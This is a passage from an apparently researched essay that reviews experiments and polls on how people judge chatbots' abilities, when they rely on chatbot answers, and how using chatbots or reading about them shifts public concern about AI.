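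The form of an answer also affects whether users accept it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with a model's answers. Explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources and self-contradictory explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers. When the answers came with neither explanations nor sources, participants agreed with 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so this doesn't mean that people generally prefer false answers. But users also tend to save their hardest questions for a novelty check, and on those they may be just as poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

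### From the check to the decision

No study seems to have measured whether passing a novelty check makes people use a model more. The experiments do show that one answer can change what people expect of a model on another question, that a model's errors lower what people will pay to use it, and that odd mistakes can put people off a chatbot. It is an inference that a web search that finds no match, or a solved home-made puzzle, adds to these effects.

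Research on reliance in general has a similar gap. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate three things that researchers often treat as one: whether a user suspects an answer, whether they check it, and whether it affects their decision. Nearly all of the 18 studies in their table measured the decision, but only two looked at suspicion and six at checking, none of it for novelty. When a warning makes people accept fewer wrong answers, researchers usually infer that it did so by making them suspicious.

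Blanchard and colleagues also caution against treating satisfaction as a measure of good decisions. In one experiment they review, people shopping for a car enjoyed searching with a language model more than with an ordinary search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A user who reports being impressed that an answer passed their check may likewise be satisfied with the model but no better at deciding when to use it.

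The survey of "vibe-testing" by Itzhak and colleagues comes closer to real choices between models. Among its mostly technical respondents, 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its test scores suggested. One of their most common methods was to try tasks from their own work, which represent later use better than clever puzzles do. But the survey didn't record whether anyone adopted or dropped a model as a result.

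An experiment in the same study shows how much the choice of test questions can matter. The researchers had AI judges compare pairs of models from the point of view of imaginary users. When the user was a beginner at programming, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B on standard questions, and 77% after the researchers rewrote the questions to suit the beginner. If real people judge as these AI judges did, testers who write their own prompts could well prefer different models.

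Two participants in the survey by Vafa and colleagues mentioned retrieval but drew opposite conclusions about how the model would perform. One thought the model had "a database of regular and already answered questions" and expected it to answer the next question easily. The other noted that an online search could answer both questions, and so assumed the model would do badly. Two remarks can't show how common either view is, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone who suspects copying will trust a model less.

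There is even less evidence about organisations. Dreyfuss and Raux describe their theory of adoption in terms of a firm deciding which tasks to give an AI, but they tested it on individuals playing for small bonuses. They also cite an experiment in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. The experiment shows that misplaced confidence can do harm at work, but not where the confidence came from. A company that tries a new model on a few of its own problems before buying it may be influenced by how novel the problems were, the price, or what its competitors use.

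An experiment could fill the gap for individuals. Researchers could show all participants the same correct answer from a model, but tell only half of them that a careful search had found no earlier source. All participants would then bid for the chance to use the model on a different task, as in the experiment with the diagrams. If those who were told about the search bid more, novelty checks affect reliance. Comparing the bids with the model's performance on the second task would show whether the extra trust was justified.

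## What impressions of ability do to public views of risk

The surveyor's success with his fields may also change what he thinks of AI in general. He might decide that a program able to do his old job is dangerous, or that anything so useful can't be much of a threat. Pollsters know a good deal about how worried people are, but much less about whether impressions like his affect that worry.

### What people think a chatbot does

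In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?*, a re-analysis of their data, gives these results.

| What the chatbot is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
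| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes | 6% |

The second answer is correct. Regular users chose it no more often than other people did (27%), while 44% of them chose the database. When the pollsters asked how AI learns to write, 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions, which is roughly how Block's imaginary machine works. About half of the public knew that chatbots can make things up, and users were no more likely to know this than non-users.

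These questions are about how a chatbot works, not how able it is. Someone who believes in the database may think it contains almost everything, and someone who chose word-guessing may think the guesses are brilliant or useless. No option said that the chatbot works the answer out, so the surveyor would have had no suitable choice.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Asked about the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16% a positive one, and 31% both equally. Fewer people (31%) expected a negative effect on their own lives, and 23% expected a positive one. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly.

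People think of different technologies when they hear "AI." Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% of people in the same survey named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, and 3% said search engines. Someone who expects AI to harm society may therefore have formed that view without considering a chatbot's answers.

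### Why the same impression can frighten or reassure

Someone who thinks a chatbot only looks things up has little reason to fear dangers that depend on ability, such as AI that escapes human control or breaks into computer networks unaided. They may still worry about what the company does with their questions. They may also trust the answers too much, since a database entry sounds like something a person has checked.

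People who credit a chatbot with reasoning may fear it more or trust it more. The surveyor might think that if it can plan the division of a field, it can also plan a fraud. Or he might come to rely on it every week and find it hard to imagine it doing harm. He could also trust the chatbot he uses and fear the one that comes after it.

Concern about AI also consists of more than one attitude. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. Questions about catastrophic risks to humanity fell into one group, and questions about present harms such as bias and misinformation into another. An impression of ability could therefore raise concern about catastrophic risks without affecting concern about present harms.

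Few studies measure perceived ability and perceived risk in the same people. *Suspicious of AI?* surveyed 300 people on how intelligent they thought AI was and how threatened they felt. But the study was designed to explain belief in conspiracies about AI, and its main finding concerns how autonomous people think AI is, not how intelligent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a survey of 1,099 US adults that measured trust in AI and perceived risk, including the risk of human extinction. Trust is a poor substitute for perceived ability, since people can distrust a system because they think it is clever.

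Even a strong correlation between impressions of AI's ability and views of its risk would not show which causes the other. People who already fear AI may be more willing to believe that it can do remarkable things.

### What happens when people use ChatGPT

At first sight, Pew's figures suggest that using chatbots makes people more worried about AI. 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, and 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* gives later Pew figures, in which the share of under-30s more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

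However, young people differ from older people in more than their use of chatbots. For example, most of their working lives are still ahead of them, so they have more to lose if AI replaces jobs. An experiment that randomly assigns who uses a chatbot can separate the effect of use from these differences.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom. All had ChatGPT accounts, though most used ChatGPT less than once a week. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for the tasks and told the other 537 not to.

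The ChatGPT users were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it, and 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from AI. The researchers had predicted that they would think worse of AI and fear more for their jobs. On average, their fear of losing their jobs didn't change, but women who used ChatGPT were less afraid of losing work to somebody better with technology (7% against 13%), while men were slightly more afraid (10% against 8%).

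This is the best evidence about how a chatbot's performance affects concern, and it suggests that a good performance reassures people. The vast majority of the users rated ChatGPT as useful, so they presumably had a good impression of it. But people can find a program useful for writing an email without being astonished by it. ChatGPT was also much weaker in 2023, and the researchers asked their questions immediately after the tasks.

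Familiarity alone might also explain the result. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) reports a pilot study in which about 20 students felt less threatened by AI after a session on ChatGPT's limits. A before-and-after comparison of so few students is weak evidence. But if the effect was real, people became less worried both after ChatGPT had helped them and after they had learned where it fails, so time spent with the program may matter more than how well it performs.

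### Human-like descriptions

Researchers can change how they describe a model instead of having people use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen of Princeton University and colleagues showed each of 470 participants one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

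| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video thus raised the first two ratings by about half a point each, but its viewers rated their trust in a model's answers lower than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7).

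In a second experiment, 604 people saw the same videos or none and answered factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Some of Theta's replies contradicted themselves. In one, divers could explore the sunken city of Port Royal, but the authorities had banned diving there. Participants accepted between 74% and 77% of Theta's answers whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants.

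The second experiment also suggests that a few minutes of use can undo part of a video's effect. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated the models' cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave them 5.8, and those who rated them afterwards gave 5.4. Theta was unusually unreliable, so working with a more reliable model might not have lowered the ratings.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked about danger, which Chen and colleagues did not. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version included the remark that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions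 on losing control of AI, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. A Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect, favoured either no effect or a small one. To check that one reading session could change people's answers at all, the researchers had also given 97 people articles that warned of catastrophic risks, and these shifted their views substantially.

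The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because the companion video made claims about what language models are, whereas Hou's articles changed only the wording. Still, the studies make it doubtful that people become much more afraid when they think slightly more highly of a model's mind. The alarming articles are harder to interpret because they included the claim that AI's abilities may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, so readers heard at the same time that AI was becoming very able and that it was dangerous.

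### Headlines and forecasts

Hoes and Gilardi tested shorter messages in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, in 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophic harm by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rise was 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, which could be due to chance given how many comparisons the researchers made.

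"Capability" is a slightly misleading label here, because the question was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed several judgements and later asked about likelihood and impact separately. Their results show that a warning can slightly raise perceived danger, but not that admiration for a model's abilities does so.

A forecast of greater ability is closer to the surveyor's situation because it tells people what AI will be able to do. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A fourth group received no date.

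According to ScienceBlog, participants accepted that automation might come a bit sooner, but their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Oddly, the most distant date, 2060, made participants worry more about losing jobs. Menon calls people's beliefs about automation "stubborn". Reading a paragraph about experts is less vivid than watching a chatbot do one's own work, but the result shows that people can raise their estimate of what AI will do without wanting anything different from the government.

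### Jobs, privacy and distrust

Many reasons for concern about AI don't depend on whether a model reasons. In Pew's February survey, 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and a company can leak a customer's chats however its model produces answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of people in a survey by the Annenberg center said the government had done too little to regulate AI. It also mentions protests by people who fear that new data centres will raise energy costs, though any increase would be the same if chatbots were only copying.

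Pew found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government on this rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president explains these opposite shifts much better than chatbots' abilities do, because both parties' supporters had seen the same chatbots.

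People must believe that AI can do their work, or soon will be able to, before they fear that it will replace them, so fear for jobs is the most plausible way for impressions of ability to increase concern. But people worried about their jobs before impressive chatbots existed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, cites one from 2018 in which 29% of people in the United Kingdom said they would avoid AI because they feared it might take their jobs. And in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, doing typical office tasks with ChatGPT didn't make people more afraid for their jobs on average.

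People can be pessimistic about AI without knowing much about it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and automation but widespread pessimism about their effect on work.

News coverage probably contributes too. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. This is only correlational evidence, since chatbot use and much else grew over the same period. The experiments with alarming headlines and articles are better evidence that coverage can increase concern, though they measured concern only minutes after people read them.

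### Whether sceptics judge from the wrong tools

Scott Alexander's theory is that sceptics won't pay for the better models and judge AI by search summaries instead. Willison quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI and had made a similar argument earlier. When Mollick asked audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used, almost everyone had used the free one and almost nobody had used GPT-4. He thought this explained why most people were unimpressed by AI.

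Few US adults pay for AI chatbots themselves. In a March survey of 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 4% paid for ChatGPT, 3% for Gemini and 1% for Claude. Microsoft's Copilot had the most paying users, at 5%, and another 10% had it through an employer or school. People also commonly encounter AI through search summaries. Of those who had used Gemini in the past week, 47% had seen an AI answer at the top of Google's results, while 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself.

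No published poll seems to compare what paying and non-paying users think AI can do, or how dangerous they think it is. If one did, it would probably find that payers think more highly of AI, but that wouldn't prove Alexander's claim about beliefs, because people who already think highly of AI are more likely to pay. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a gap between heavy users and the general public, but it has the same problem because nobody assigned people to use AI heavily.

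Price may also matter less than what people ask. OpenAI lets free users send its default model 10 messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one (Michigan Public, 2026). Subscribers get more messages and smarter models. But 62% of the AI users in the Ipsos survey had done only one or two quick tasks on the day they used AI most. Many of them would rarely have reached the limit, and a quick request for a recipe might not reveal much difference between a good model and an excellent one.

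People can also doubt AI's abilities and still worry about its risks. In the Ipsos survey, at most about 15% of adults paid for any of the AI services it covered. In Pew's survey a month earlier, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most of them can't have been paying for the best models, so people can worry about AI without having seen what it does at its best.

### How large the effect might be

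The experiments suggest that a single encounter changes general concern about AI by between zero and about ten percentage points. The upper figure comes mainly from one British experiment in 2023, so a new experiment with current models could easily change this estimate. A useful encounter seems more likely to lower concern than raise it.

An effect of that size would hardly show in national polls. Chatbot use among US adults rose by about 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. If every new user became ten percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat, the national figure would fall by only 1.6 points (0.16 × 10). By comparison, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose by 24 points in five years. Repeated use might have a much larger effect than one session, in either direction, but none of these experiments followed people for months.

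No study seems to have shown people a striking success by an AI, such as a solved research problem, and then measured how dangerous they think AI is. Nor does any study seem to have tested whether people worry more after a novelty check persuades them that a model can reason. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which people read about a use of AI either with or without a failure. But the tool was imaginary, and the researchers asked about general feelings towards AI before people read the scenario, so they couldn't measure how the failure affected those feelings.

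The effect of viral failures is just as uncertain. Thousands of people may have seen chatbots recommend walking to the car wash, but no pollster seems to have compared opinions before and after the mistake spread. The effect could also depend on which danger people have in mind. Someone who fears that AI will take control of the world may find the mistake reassuring, while a patient whose hospital has just started using a chatbot may not.
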